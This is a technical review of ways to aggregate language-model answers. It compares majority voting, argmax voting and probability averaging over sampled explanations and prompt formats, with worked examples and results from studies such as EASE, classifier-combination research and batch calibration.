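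Althoubi got a more discouraging result with newer models. He tested seven confidence-weighted votes on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after he corrected for the number of tests. This strict correction can hide small gains, but the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, which left little room for improvement. In Qwen3 8B, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but less likely to be correct when it was on.

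Both studies used weighted votes instead of averaging label probabilities. A weighted vote gives all of an explanation's weight to the label the model output, while averaging divides that weight among the labels according to their probabilities. Both methods depend on the model being more confident in correct answers than in wrong answers to the same question, and Althoubi's reversal suggests that this should be checked before either method is used with a reasoning model.

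### Weighting the explanations too

Soft aggregation gives every explanation the same total influence, even if one of them is nonsense. Becker and Soatto give the example "the answer is always (a)", an explanation that could make the model very confident and would lead to the right answer on some questions. They therefore weight each explanation by the model's estimate of the probability that it follows logically from the question. They aimed to measure confidence in an answer, but apart from the weights, their formula is the same average of label probabilities.

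The full EASE method also uses weights:

$$\arg\max_y \sum_{j=1}^{N} \omega_j \, q_j(y)$$

The weight *ω<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether explanation *e<sub>j</sub>* is a good one. The prompt for this question contains examples of good and bad explanations. The good ones come with the labelled training examples. Yu and colleagues get the bad ones by having the model explain and label the same examples, then taking explanations that led to a wrong label.

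In one of their cases, the premise is that a man works on a computer while two people sit and talk, and the hypothesis is that he is an IT worker removing a virus. The correct label is Maybe, but the model's sampled labels were four Yes, three Maybe and two No. The weighted totals were 1.85 for Maybe, 1.78 for Yes and 0.92 for No, so weighting corrected the label by a margin of 0.07 without using label probabilities. Weighting the labels and averaging their probabilities are separate changes, and a benchmark result for the full method doesn't show which one helped.

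### The firefighter example in full

The firefighter case, in which the correct label is No, uses averaging without weights. The table shows all nine explanations in shortened form.

| Explanation, shortened | Yes | Maybe | No | Sampled label | Argmax label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is in front of the truck and the ambulance | 0.369 | 0.419 | 0.175 | Maybe | Maybe |
| An ambulance is not a truck | 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.953 | No | No |
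| The truck may not be an ambulance | 0.002 | 0.880 | 0.105 | Maybe | Maybe |
| Ambulances are not fire trucks | 0.001 | 0.372 | 0.614 | Maybe | No |
| The guy is in front of a truck | 0.391 | 0.194 | 0.378 | Yes | Yes |
| The man is in front of the truck | 0.418 | 0.198 | 0.364 | Yes | Yes |
| Fire trucks and ambulances differ | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.995 | No | No |
| A firefighter is a man | 0.928 | 0.036 | 0.027 | Yes | Yes |
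| He may not be an ambulance driver | 0.001 | 0.552 | 0.456 | Maybe | Maybe |
| **Total probability** | **2.111** | **2.697** | **4.067** | | |

The majority vote wrongly picks Maybe. Correcting the one sampled label that differs from its argmax label produces a three-way tie. Averaging picks No by a clear margin. (The printed probabilities are slightly off, since those in the ninth row add up to 1.009, but the error is far too small to change the order.)

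The label No wins partly because it got 1.51 from the six explanations that favored other labels, in addition to 2.56 from the three that favored it. After the two explanations that only place the man in front of a truck, Yes led No by less than 0.06, yet both kinds of vote count these near-ties as full votes for Yes. The result also depends on the two most confident explanations, which state that the vehicles are different. Removing one of them would leave No in the lead, but removing both would make Maybe win by 2.65 to 2.12.

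The sampled labels were also unlucky. If the model drew nine new labels from these probabilities, with each row rescaled to add up to one, No would get 4.1 votes on average. An ordinary majority vote over these same explanations would then correctly choose No about 69% of the time, with ties broken at random.

Yu and colleagues chose this example to show averaging at its best, and it isn't evidence of how often averaging corrects a wrong label. The result is closer in their other example, where the question is whether every citizen of Samoa could send a letter to a different employee of the bank JPMorgan Chase. The correct answer is True. The sampled labels were six Falses and three Trues. The argmax labels were four of each, and one explanation gave both labels equal probability. The probabilities added up to 4.77 for True and 4.14 for False, so averaging again picked the correct label.

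However, nearly all of that lead comes from one explanation, after which the model gave True a probability of 0.809. Without it, both totals would be 3.96. Averaging also doesn't address the model's frequent failure to draw the right conclusion from facts in its explanations. Eight of the nine explanations state that the bank has more employees than Samoa has citizens, which makes the answer True, but the model favored True after only four of them. One gave Samoa's population as about 195,000 and the bank's staff as 260,000, and the model still put 0.614 on False. Averaging gave the right answer because the model happened to be more confident when it favored True.

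### The sum rule in older research

Engineers were adding class probabilities long before language models. In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) studied systems that combine several classifiers, each using different features of the same object. They compared adding the probabilities (the sum rule) with multiplying them (the product rule) and several other methods, including a vote that counts each classifier's most probable class. This corresponds to the argmax vote, not to a vote over sampled labels.

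They derive the sum rule from the product rule. If the features are independent within each class, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of class *w* from *R* classifiers as proportional to

$$P(w)^{-(R-1)} \prod_{i=1}^{R} P(w \mid x_i)$$

where *P*(*w*) is the probability of the class before anyone looks at the object. Now suppose that each classifier changes this prior only slightly, so that *P*(*w* | *x<sub>i</sub>*) = *P*(*w*)(1 + *δ<sub>i</sub>*) with a small *δ<sub>i</sub>*. Multiplying out and ignoring products of the small terms leaves

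$$P(w)\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{R} \delta_i\Big) = (1-R)\,P(w) + \sum_{i=1}^{R} P(w \mid x_i)$$

If all the classes are equally likely beforehand, the term with *P*(*w*) is the same for each, and the predicted class is the one with the largest sum of probabilities.

Kittler and colleagues admit that the assumption of small changes is unrealistic in most applications. It clearly fails in the firefighter example, where one explanation moved the probability of No to 0.995. Yet the sum rule did well in their experiments, including one that combined four classifiers to read 2,213 handwritten digits from US mail.

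| Method | Digits read correctly |
|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 94.77% |
| Median of the probabilities | 98.19% |
| Sum rule | 98.05% |
| Majority vote over most probable classes | 97.96% |
| Highest single probability | 93.93% |
| Lowest single probability | 86.00% |
| Product rule | 84.69% |

Combining the classifiers helped a great deal, but the sum rule classified only about two more digits correctly than the vote did. In an identity verification test, combining face, profile and voice by the sum rule halved the error rate of the best single method, from 1.4% to 0.7%. The product rule brought no improvement.

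Their explanation is that the sum rule is less sensitive to errors in the probabilities. Suppose three classifiers should give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.02, but the third gives it 0.01 instead. This error halves the product but lowers the sum only from 1.72 to 1.71.

Later work showed that whether summing or voting works better depends on how the classifiers' errors are distributed. In *Sum versus vote fusion in multiple classifier systems*, Kittler and Alkoot (2003) considered two classes and equally good classifiers with independent errors. They proved that the sum rule always beats the vote when the errors are normally distributed. In simulations with heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are more common, the vote sometimes did better. One very large error can shift the average a lot, but it changes at most one vote. A prompt variant that produces extreme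 probabilities could likewise distort the average.

These results apply only partly to language models. Explanations sampled from one model for one question are less varied than four classifiers with different designs, and their errors are unlikely to be independent. Sampling explanations is closer to a setup that Kittler and colleagues describe but don't study, in which all the classifiers see the same information and estimate the same probability. The argument for averaging is then simply that it reduces noise, which doesn't require the assumption of small changes.

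### Multiplying instead of adding

The alternative to an ordinary (arithmetic) average is a geometric one, which multiplies the *N* probabilities and takes the *N*th root. With equal priors, it ranks the labels as the product rule does. It also gives the same ranking as averaging the raw scores before the softmax, so a developer who averages raw scores is using the geometric version, perhaps unknowingly.

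The two averages often agree. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) proved in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* that they always agree for two classes and two classifiers. If *a* and *b* are the two classifiers' probabilities for one class, the product rule picks that class when *ab* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Multiplying out the right side and cancelling *ab* leaves *a* + *b* > 1, which is the condition for the sum rule to pick the same class.

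Arithmetic and geometric averaging also both favor No in the firefighter example. The geometric averages are about 0.30 for No, 0.14 for Maybe and less than 0.02 for Yes, compared with arithmetic averages of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.23. Yes drops so far because its probability was 0.002 or less with five of the explanations.

With more explanations, a single one can outweigh all the others under a geometric average. Suppose there are two labels, eight explanations give A a probability of 0.8, and a ninth gives it 0.00001. The arithmetic average for A is 0.71, so A wins, but under the geometric average B wins. That would be right if the ninth explanation were strong, independent evidence against A. But a language model can assign a probability that low because of an irrelevant sentence or an odd choice of words, and the arithmetic average limits how much any one explanation can change the result.

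## Across sampled explanations, does averaging beat voting and other corrections?

Averaging label probabilities beat majority voting in every comparison that Yu and colleagues ran. But the argmax vote also beat majority voting, and averaging's lead over the argmax vote was usually a handful of questions. Their EASE study seems to be the only one that tests all three rules on the same kind of sampled explanations. It used Google's PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-L and the open models FLAN-UL2 (20 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion). These models date from 2023, so the size of the differences may not carry over to current models.

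### The experiment

The researchers used seven datasets. E-SNLI, the source of the firefighter example, and the three rounds of ANLI test natural language inference. People wrote the ANLI items to fool models. ECQA and OpenbookQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, and StrategyQA asks true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer.

For each question, the prompt contained up to 48 worked examples, and the model generated nine explanations with labels at temperature 0.7. The accuracies are averages over five test sets of 300 questions each, or 100 each for OpenbookQA, which has only 500 test questions. FLAN-UL2 was tested only on StrategyQA because its training had included labelled data from the other datasets.

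Full EASE combines averaging with quality weights for the explanations. Yu and colleagues also tested each component alone, so the table shows their separate effects (accuracy in percent).

| Model | Majority vote | Averaging only | Weighting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, seven datasets | 69.21 | 71.37 | 70.73 | 71.92 |
| PaLM 2-L, seven datasets | 82.19 | 83.79 | 83.18 | 84.40 |
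| Llama 2 7B, seven datasets | 49.77 | 52.81 | 49.91 | 53.28 |
| FLAN-UL2, StrategyQA | 76.01 | 77.31 | 77.78 | 78.70 |

Averaging alone added 1.3 to 3.0 points. It beat the majority vote in all 22 combinations of model and dataset. The combinations aren't independent, because the models answered questions from the same datasets, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If averaging were no better or worse than voting, it would win on all seven datasets with one model about once in 128 tries. In a further test, Llama 2 read English examples and answered in German, French, Spanish and Chinese. Averaging won in all four languages, by a mean of 2.0 points.

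The gains for PaLM 2-S ranged from 0.4 points on OpenbookQA to 5.2 on E-SNLI, which accounted for a third of the total. Voting was an unusually weak baseline on E-SNLI. A single greedy answer in the predict-then-explain format, where the explanation can't affect the label, scored 71.02% with PaLM 2-S, compared with 68.68% for a vote over nine explanations. With PaLM 2-L, the single greedy answer scored 88.84%, and averaging over nine generated explanations scored only 0.1 points higher, at 88.94%.

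### What the quality weights add

Weighting without averaging raised the accuracy of the two PaLM models by 1.5 and 1.0 points. It did almost nothing for Llama 2, whose accuracy fell on three of the seven datasets. Adding the weights to averaging raised accuracy by about half a point for each of these three models. In three of the 22 combinations, it lowered accuracy compared with averaging alone.

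In one published example, the question is whether Hermione Granger, a Harry Potter character, is eligible for the Order of the British Empire. The correct answer is False, but five of the nine sampled labels were True. The explanations for False had an average weight of 0.65, compared with 0.44 for those supporting True, so False had the higher weighted total, 2.59 to 2.18.

Three of the four explanations that support the label False point out that she is fictional. The fourth wrongly claims that the character isn't a British citizen, but it got a weight of 0.602. The model had learned from examples in which an explanation counted as "bad" if it had led to a wrong label, so the weight measures whether an explanation seems likely to lead to the right answer, whether or not it is true.

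Poor weights are worse than none. On E-SNLI with PaLM 2-S, the researchers compared several ways of scoring explanations, all without averaging:

| Source of the weights | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No weights (majority vote) | 68.68 |
| Model's rating, after examples of good and bad explanations | 69.82 |
| Model's comparison of pairs of explanations | 69.25 |
| Word overlap between explanation and input | 67.72 |
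| Model's rating, without examples | 66.84 |
| A separate entailment model | 64.87 |

The words used for the rating also affected the results. With full EASE on E-SNLI, "Yes" and "No" gave 75.01%, "True" and "False" gave 73.75%, and the nonsense words "Foo" and "Jaa" gave 74.12%. Since the nonsense words did better than "True" and "False", differences of this size seem to be partly noise.

People's judgments offer some support for the weights. Four raters compared two explanations for each of 80 questions per dataset, and the model's ratings matched their preferences more often than word overlap or the entailment model did. But the raters knew the correct answer and had to choose the explanation that would lead to it. Their preferences, like the model's ratings, measured usefulness, so the result doesn't show that the weights track sound reasoning.

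### Averaging against the argmax vote

Averaging and the argmax vote both remove the noise from drawing the label at random. The inconsistency ratio measures this noise, and Yu and colleagues found values between 10.0% and 14.6%.

For one explanation *e*, the chance that the sampled label differs from the argmax label is one minus the probability of the argmax label at the sampling temperature. If *q<sub>e</sub>*(*y*) is the probability of label *y* at that temperature, then

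$$\text{expected inconsistency ratio} = \mathbb{E}_e\big[1 - \max_y q_e(y)\big]$$

The observed ratios therefore imply that the leading label had an average probability of about 85% to 90%. These short explanations usually determined the label, but sampling could still produce a less likely one.

The next table compares four ways of choosing a label. According to the paper, the comparison uses no quality weights. The majority-vote figures come from the main experiment, and all figures are percentages.

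| Model and dataset | Inconsistency ratio | Majority vote | Argmax vote | Averaging | Generation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, E-SNLI | 14.60 | 68.68 | 73.20 | 73.84 | 70.77 |
| PaLM 2-L, E-SNLI | 10.06 | 87.34 | 87.90 | 88.21 | 82.20 |
| PaLM 2-S, OpenbookQA | 13.96 | 83.47 | 83.68 | 83.91 | 78.07 |
| PaLM 2-L, OpenbookQA | 10.71 | 92.88 | 93.51 | 93.72 | 84.38 |
| FLAN-UL2, StrategyQA | 10.00 | 76.01 | 78.42 | 78.70 | 72.80 |

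Most of the improvement comes from using the argmax label. On E-SNLI with PaLM 2-S, that step added 4.5 points and averaging another 0.6. In the other four rows, averaging added 0.2 or 0.3 points to the argmax vote. The two steps contributed about equally only on OpenbookQA with PaLM 2-S, where the whole gain was 0.4 points.

Yu and colleagues say the gain is clearer where inconsistency is more severe, citing the first row. The third row doesn't fit this pattern, because the two pairs with ratios near 14% had the largest and smallest gains in the table. A stray label changes the outcome only if the vote is close, so the number of close votes probably matters more than the number of stray labels.

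Averaging beat the argmax vote by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. On OpenbookQA, which has 500 questions, that lead was about one question with each PaLM model. On the other datasets, with 1,500 questions, it was about ten questions with PaLM 2-S and four or five in the remaining two rows.

A single accuracy near 74% on 1,500 questions has a standard error of 1.1 points. Comparing two rules on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions that exactly one rule gets right affect the difference. Even so, a lead of ten questions would be significant at the usual 5% level only if there were no more than about 26 such questions. If there were 50, split 30 to 20, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many there were. The 4.5-point gain from the argmax step, about 68 questions, would be significant even if the two rules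 had been tested on separate sets of questions.

The published paper states that all its results passed a significance test against the baselines, but that can't be right for every comparison. On OpenbookQA with PaLM 2-S, full EASE scored 84.10% and a baseline called PromptBoost scored 83.91%, again a difference of about one question.

### Two figures that don't match

Two of the averaging figures in the comparison conflict with the main results. For PaLM 2-L on E-SNLI, the table lists 88.21%, but in the main experiment weighting alone scored 88.21% and averaging alone scored 88.94%. For FLAN-UL2, the table lists 78.70%, which is the score of full EASE, while averaging alone scored 77.31%. An earlier version of the paper by Yu and colleagues contains the same two figures, so the final edit didn't introduce them.

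This matters because the differences are so small. If the argmax figures and the main results are both right, averaging beat the argmax vote by 1.0 point with PaLM 2-L but lost to it by 1.1 points with FLAN-UL2. The argmax figures in those two rows may also include quality weights, in which case neither comparison means much. The other three rows have no known problem, and averaging leads in them by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 points.

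So the experiment supports removing the random draw but barely distinguishes between the two ways of doing it. A developer who has the label probabilities can use either rule without running the model again. One who doesn't can still get the argmax vote by sampling explanations and then decoding each label greedily.

### Voting with the same computing budget

EASE spends extra computation on scoring each explanation, so a fairer comparison is with a majority vote over more explanations. Yu and colleagues made this comparison on three datasets, sampling enough additional explanations for the vote to match the computation used by the full method. The table shows accuracy in percent and also includes their results for averaging alone.

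| Model and dataset | Vote over nine | Vote at equal cost | Averaging only | Full EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, E-SNLI | 68.68 | 71.94 | 73.84 | 75.01 |
| PaLM 2-S, ECQA | 74.48 | 75.36 | 75.17 | 75.59 |
| PaLM 2-S, StrategyQA | 76.94 | 78.00 | 78.40 | 78.23 |
| PaLM 2-L, E-SNLI | 87.34 | 88.71 | 88.94 | 89.42 |
| PaLM 2-L, ECQA | 82.67 | 83.80 | 83.42 | 83.65 |
| PaLM 2-L, StrategyQA | 87.85 | 88.88 | 89.34 | 89.90 |
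| **Average** | **79.66** | **81.12** | **81.52** | **81.97** |

Full EASE won five of the six comparisons and lost on ECQA with PaLM 2-L by 0.15 points, or about two questions. Averaging alone would have lost both comparisons on ECQA. Its average lead over voting shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.4 once the vote gets the larger budget, and most of what remains comes from E-SNLI with PaLM 2-S. (This is slightly unfair to averaging, because the budget also covers the cost of the quality weights, which averaging alone doesn't need.)

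The vote should catch up as it receives more explanations, but it did so surprisingly fast. Yu and colleagues argue that their extra steps take little compute, because each generates a single token and an explanation takes many. If so, matching the compute should have given the vote only a few more explanations, yet these raised its accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points. They don't report how many explanations the vote received. Either a few more helped a great deal, or the extra steps take more compute than Yu and colleagues suggest, perhaps because the model has to read long prompts for them.

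They also varied the number of explanations and found that full EASE could outperform voting with 30% to 40% as many explanations. For someone who pays by the token, this saving may be a better reason to use label probabilities than the gain in accuracy at a fixed number of samples.

### Scoring text given a label

The last column of the four-method table turns the usual question around. Instead of asking how probable a label is after some text, it uses how probable a text is after a label. Bayes' rule connects the two:

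$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Here *x* is the input and *y* is a label. The denominator is the same for every label, so if all labels are equally likely beforehand, the label with the highest *p*(*x* | *y*) also has the highest *p*(*y* | *x*). The same reasoning applies to an explanation *e*, since *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*) is proportional to *p*(*e* | *x*, *y*) *p*(*y* | *x*).

*Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) applied the noisy channel approach to prompts. The name comes from information theory and machine translation, which treat an observed message as a distorted version of a hidden one. Given the film review "A three-hour cinema master class," the paper's example, a direct classifier compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" after the review. A channel classifier instead compares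 the probability of the review after each verdict.

If a language model's probabilities followed Bayes' rule, both methods would pick the same label. The methods can disagree because the model computes the probabilities from two differently ordered texts. The channel method also has an advantage when a model favors certain label words. Its score doesn't include the probability of the word "great", so a general preference for that word has no direct effect.

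Min and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, on 11 classification datasets with four sets of verbalizers. The corrected direct method divides each label's probability by its probability after an empty input. Each cell shows the average accuracy, then the worst-case accuracy over verbalizers and, where there were examples, over samples of training data.

| Prompt | Direct (%) | Corrected direct (%) | Channel (%) |
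|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 43.5 / 34.9 | 50.5 / 43.6 | 52.0 / 47.0 |
| 16 examples in one prompt | 38.5 / 29.1 | 48.8 / 36.9 | 58.9 / 50.8 |

The best direct method, which showed the model one example at a time and multiplied the resulting probabilities, reached 55.8% accuracy on average and 43.6% in the worst case. The channel method scored 3.1 points higher on average and 7.2 points higher in the worst case. The channel method's advantage was largely stability, since the corrected direct method had higher best-case accuracy on most datasets.

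However, the direct classifiers were very poor. With 16 examples in the prompt, plain GPT-2 scored 58.9% on one two-way sentiment test, where guessing gives about 50%. PaLM 2-L already scored 87% on E-SNLI, so an indirect method had much less to correct. The channel method was also weak at recognizing subjective sentences, scoring 60.5% at best on a two-way task. When Min and colleagues allowed a small amount of training, a direct method beat the channel method on that task and on classifying questions by type of answer. They suggest that both tasks are too unlike ordinary language modeling.

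Length is another difficulty. The log probability of a text with *n* tokens after the verbalizer *v*(*y*) is a sum over all of them:

$$\log p(x \mid v(y)) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p\big(w_t \mid v(y), w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}\big)$$

Most words in a film review are about as likely after either verdict. When the text is the same for every label, the part of the log probabilities that the labels share cancels, but small irrelevant differences remain and add up. If the choice of label shifts each of 50 log probabilities by about 0.1 in a random direction, the typical total shift is 0.1 × √50, or about 0.7. That is enough to double one label's score relative to the other, and it can hide the effect of a single informative word.

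Comparing different texts is worse. If the model writes a 10-token explanation for Yes and a 12-token one for No, and every token has a log probability of −2, the totals are −20 and −24, so the Yes explanation is about 55 times as probable just because it is shorter. Dividing by length fixes this example but still rewards common phrases over informative ones. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in text generation, where choosing the most probable text produces short and repetitive output.

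Yu and colleagues also cite the contrastive decoding paper for their generation-probability baseline, which makes it hard to know what the baseline was. Contrastive decoding is a method for generating text and has no class labels. It compares a text's likelihood under a large model and a small one, and favors text that is much more likely under the large model. Yu and colleagues describe their baseline only as the generation probability "conditioned on different verbalizers" and give no formula. They may have scored the input, the explanation or both, with or without a second model.

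Whatever this method was, it lost to the plain majority vote in four of the five rows, by 3.2 to 8.5 points, and to averaging in all five. These results are a reason to be wary of scoring text in place of labels, but they don't test noisy-channel prompting.

### An explanation for every label

All the rules so far depend on which explanations the model samples. If all nine argue for Yes, neither a vote nor an average reflects the best case for No. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) introduces X²-ICL, a method in which the model writes an explanation for every possible label before it chooses one.

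It extends X-ICL, from *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (2023). In X-ICL, each worked example includes one explanation for its correct label. The method formally looks for the most probable pair of label and explanation, which may not contain the most probable label. For example, if one explanation for Yes has a joint probability of 0.20 with its label and three explanations for No have 0.15 each, the most probable pair contains Yes, although the three No pairs total 0.45.

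In X²-ICL, GPT-4o first writes an explanation for every label, right or wrong, of eight worked examples. The model under test reads these, writes its own explanation for each label of the new input, and picks the label with the most valid reasoning. The model reads all the explanations together, so it doesn't vote over or sum separate answers.

Honda and Oka tested five models on eight datasets that differ from the worked examples in ways designed to mislead, and on two, SNLI and QQP, that come from the same source as the examples. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four sets of worked examples. In QQP and PAWS, the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

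| Model and dataset | No explanations | One explanation | One for every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ANLI round 3 | 61.58 | 65.07 | 67.70 |
| GPT-4o, PAWS | 65.15 | 63.80 | 70.85 |
| GPT-4o, SNLI (same source) | 90.95 | 90.00 | 90.25 |
| GPT-4o, QQP (same source) | 83.65 | 82.75 | 78.85 |
| Phi-4 14B, PAWS | 69.45 | 68.20 | 75.90 |
| Phi-4 14B, SNLI (same source) | 85.45 | 90.00 | 80.45 |
| Phi-4 14B, QQP (same source) | 81.10 | 80.60 | 70.75 |

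X²-ICL beat both alternatives on six to eight of the eight misleading datasets, depending on the model. It often did worse on familiar data, where Phi-4 scored about 10 points lower on both datasets than it did with a single explanation. The opposite results on PAWS and QQP may both occur because arguing for "no" makes a model answer "no" more often. That would help on PAWS, where sentences with different meanings share most of their words, and hurt on QQP's ordinary questions. Honda and Oka suggest instead that the generated explanations don't match the distribution of the original data.

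They also compared X²-ICL with self-consistency, using GPT-4o on the three rounds of ANLI, and X²-ICL scored 1.4, 2.0 and 2.2 points higher. But self-consistency voted over only three explanations, to match the three labels, and three votes can split evenly. Voting over nine might have narrowed the gap. They did not include averaging in the comparison.

The worked examples seem to be essential. When Honda and Oka merely told GPT-4o to explore why each label could be correct, accuracy was no better than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the model often didn't argue for each label at all. The EASE study included an older method of this kind, FLamE, which writes explanations for each label and picks the label with the highest raw score. It averaged 75.5% with PaLM 2-L, well below the 82.2% of a majority vote. (Yu and colleagues had replaced FLamE's trained classifier with the language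 model, which may have weakened it.)

Considering every label can also lead a model to reason beyond what the task requires. In one case, GPT-4o inferred that a film wasn't in English because it had won the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film, a sensible inference that didn't match the dataset's label. In 7 of 100 cases that Honda and Oka checked, the single explanation led to the right label and X²-ICL didn't. Three of those involved outside knowledge that the task wasn't supposed to use. X²-ICL also takes more computation, and Honda and Oka didn't measure whether it makes repeated answers more consistent.

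### Later tests of averaging

No later study seems to repeat the EASE comparison on newer models. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its method, ThinkMerge, samples several long chains of reasoning, then writes one answer by averaging the raw scores for each next token across the chains. For a one-token label, this is the geometric average described in the previous section.

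They report that ThinkMerge matches or slightly beats majority voting on competition maths and hard science questions. With two chains per problem on AIME 2025, a maths contest with 30 problems, their results were (accuracy in percent):

| Model | Vote, two chains | ThinkMerge, two chains | Vote, shortest chains | ThinkMerge, shortest chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 63.3 | 66.7 | 70.7 | 65.3 |
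| Qwen3 14B | 70.7 | 72.0 | 75.3 | 74.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 40.7 | 41.3 | 50.7 | 48.0 |

The first comparison shows very little, because two votes either agree or tie, and with random tie-breaking the result is on average exactly as accurate as a single chain. In the last two columns, which use only the shortest chains, voting beat ThinkMerge with all three models, and the choice of chains mattered more than the method of combining them.

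Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, reach a similar result for maths by a different route. They sample *S* groups of *K* reasoning chains and score an answer *a* to question *x* by

$$\sum_{s=1}^{S} \prod_{i=1}^{K} \pi\big(a \mid x, z_i^{(s)}\big)$$

where *π* is the probability of the answer after chain *z*. With *K* = 1, this is the same sum as soft probability aggregation. With a single group, it is the product rule. The settings in between approximate the total probability of an answer raised to the power *K*, which favors answers that many chains support. On maths with small Qwen models, their method stayed close to majority voting. It did best on code, where two correct programs rarely match word for word and so can't be counted as votes for the same answer. Class labels don't have that problem.

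Other recent methods still use voting but weight the votes differently. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, give less weight to longer chains because these tend to be wrong more often. They report consistent gains over plain voting and confidence-based weighting, which fits the advantage of short chains in the table above. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) proposes another weight that, like length, needs no token probabilities.

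The evidence for using the full set of probabilities is better when the labels are points on a scale. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares two ways of getting a score from a model that grades text. One takes the most probable score, and the other averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives 3 a probability of 0.40, 4 a probability of 0.35 and 5 a probability of 0.25, the first method returns 3 and the second returns 3.85. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

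This averages within one answer rather than across explanations, and it makes no sense for unordered labels such as news topics. But the same study found that prompts without reasoning beat prompts with reasoning in 30 of 40 cases when both used the averaged score. One likely reason is that a written explanation often leaves nearly all the probability on one score, as it does with class labels.

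## Across different prompts, is it better to average or to vote?

Averaging label probabilities over several prompts gives more trustworthy probabilities than a single prompt does, but it doesn't reliably give better labels. In the broadest test of remedies for format sensitivity, averaging lowered accuracy. A majority vote left accuracy almost unchanged, but that result comes from different models than the averaging result.

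Choosing between averaging and voting is simpler across prompts than across sampled explanations. Each prompt variant produces one answer, usually without an explanation, and that answer is the model's most probable label. Because nothing is sampled, a majority vote over prompts is the same as an argmax vote. The remaining choice is whether each prompt should contribute one full vote or its label probabilities.

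### Ten formats and eight open models

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks from Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. It used 1,000 examples of each task. The tasks included 33 classification tasks with two to four labels and 19 multiple-choice tests, and covered maths, logic, reading comprehension, and the detection of harassment and racial stereotypes.

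The formats differed only in layout. One prompt might label the parts "Question:" and "Answer:" and letter the options, while another might capitalize those labels, replace the colons with dashes, and number the options. Every prompt included the same two worked examples, in the same format as the question. For each task and model, the researchers computed the spread in accuracy across ten formats.

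*Mind Your Format* (2024) had proposed averaging label probabilities over formats, which it called template ensembles. This is soft probability aggregation applied to formats instead of explanations. Seleznyov and colleagues averaged over five formats at a time, which significantly reduced the spread for four of the eight models but made the labels less accurate than an ordinary prompt did. Looking at each format separately, they found that a single format sometimes performed badly and skewed the average.

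*Mind Your Format* reports the opposite effect on accuracy, with gains for every model and prediction method it covers, but it notes that a small ensemble can lose accuracy if it includes a poor template.

Part of the disagreement may come from the baseline. Seleznyov and colleagues report each task's median accuracy over formats, which one terrible format barely affects, while *Mind Your Format* plots baselines averaged over ten templates. Suppose nine formats score 70% and one scores 30%. The median is 70% and the mean is 66%, so an ensemble that scored 68% would look harmful against the median and helpful against the mean. The mean is the fairer baseline for a developer who picks a format without testing it, and the median is fairer for one who has checked that the format isn't a bad one.

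### How one format can outweigh four

Suppose a task has two labels. The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.60 under each of four formats and 0.02 under a fifth. The average is 0.484, so averaging picks the wrong label, while a vote picks the right one by four to one.

More generally, let *k* good formats give the correct label an average probability of *p*, and let one bad format give it almost zero. Averaging then picks the correct label only if

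$$p > \frac{k+1}{2k}$$

With four good formats, *p* has to exceed 0.625, but with nine, 0.556 is enough. This fits the warning in *Mind Your Format* about small ensembles.

A bad format does this much damage only if the model is confidently wrong under it. If the model is unsure under the bad formats, a few good formats under which it is confident can outweigh them in an average, even when a vote would give the wrong answer. The safer rule therefore depends on how confident the model is under its worst prompts, which a developer can check on a small labelled sample.

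### Correcting each prompt separately

Batch calibration, introduced in *Batch Calibration* (2023), tries to remove a prompt's bias toward certain labels, so there may be no need to combine prompts at all. For each label, it computes the average log probability over a batch of *B* inputs and subtracts it:

$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_y \left[ \log p(y \mid x_i, v) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \log p(y \mid x_j, v) \right]$$

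Here *v* is the prompt variant. The method needs no labelled data and no extra calls to the model.

In an invented yes-or-no task, Yes is correct for half the inputs, and under a neutral prompt the correct label always leads by 2 in log probability. A clumsy format then adds 3 to Yes's lead over No on every input. Yes now leads by 5 where it is correct and by 1 where it isn't, so the model answers Yes to everything. The average lead for Yes is 3, and subtracting it from each input's lead restores the correct label's lead of 2 on every input.

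Subtracting the average lead can cause errors when one label really is more common. If 90% of the inputs to the neutral prompt deserve Yes, the average lead for Yes is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, even though the prompt has no bias. After the subtraction, a typical Yes leads by only 0.4, and an input where Yes led by 1 now gets the label No.

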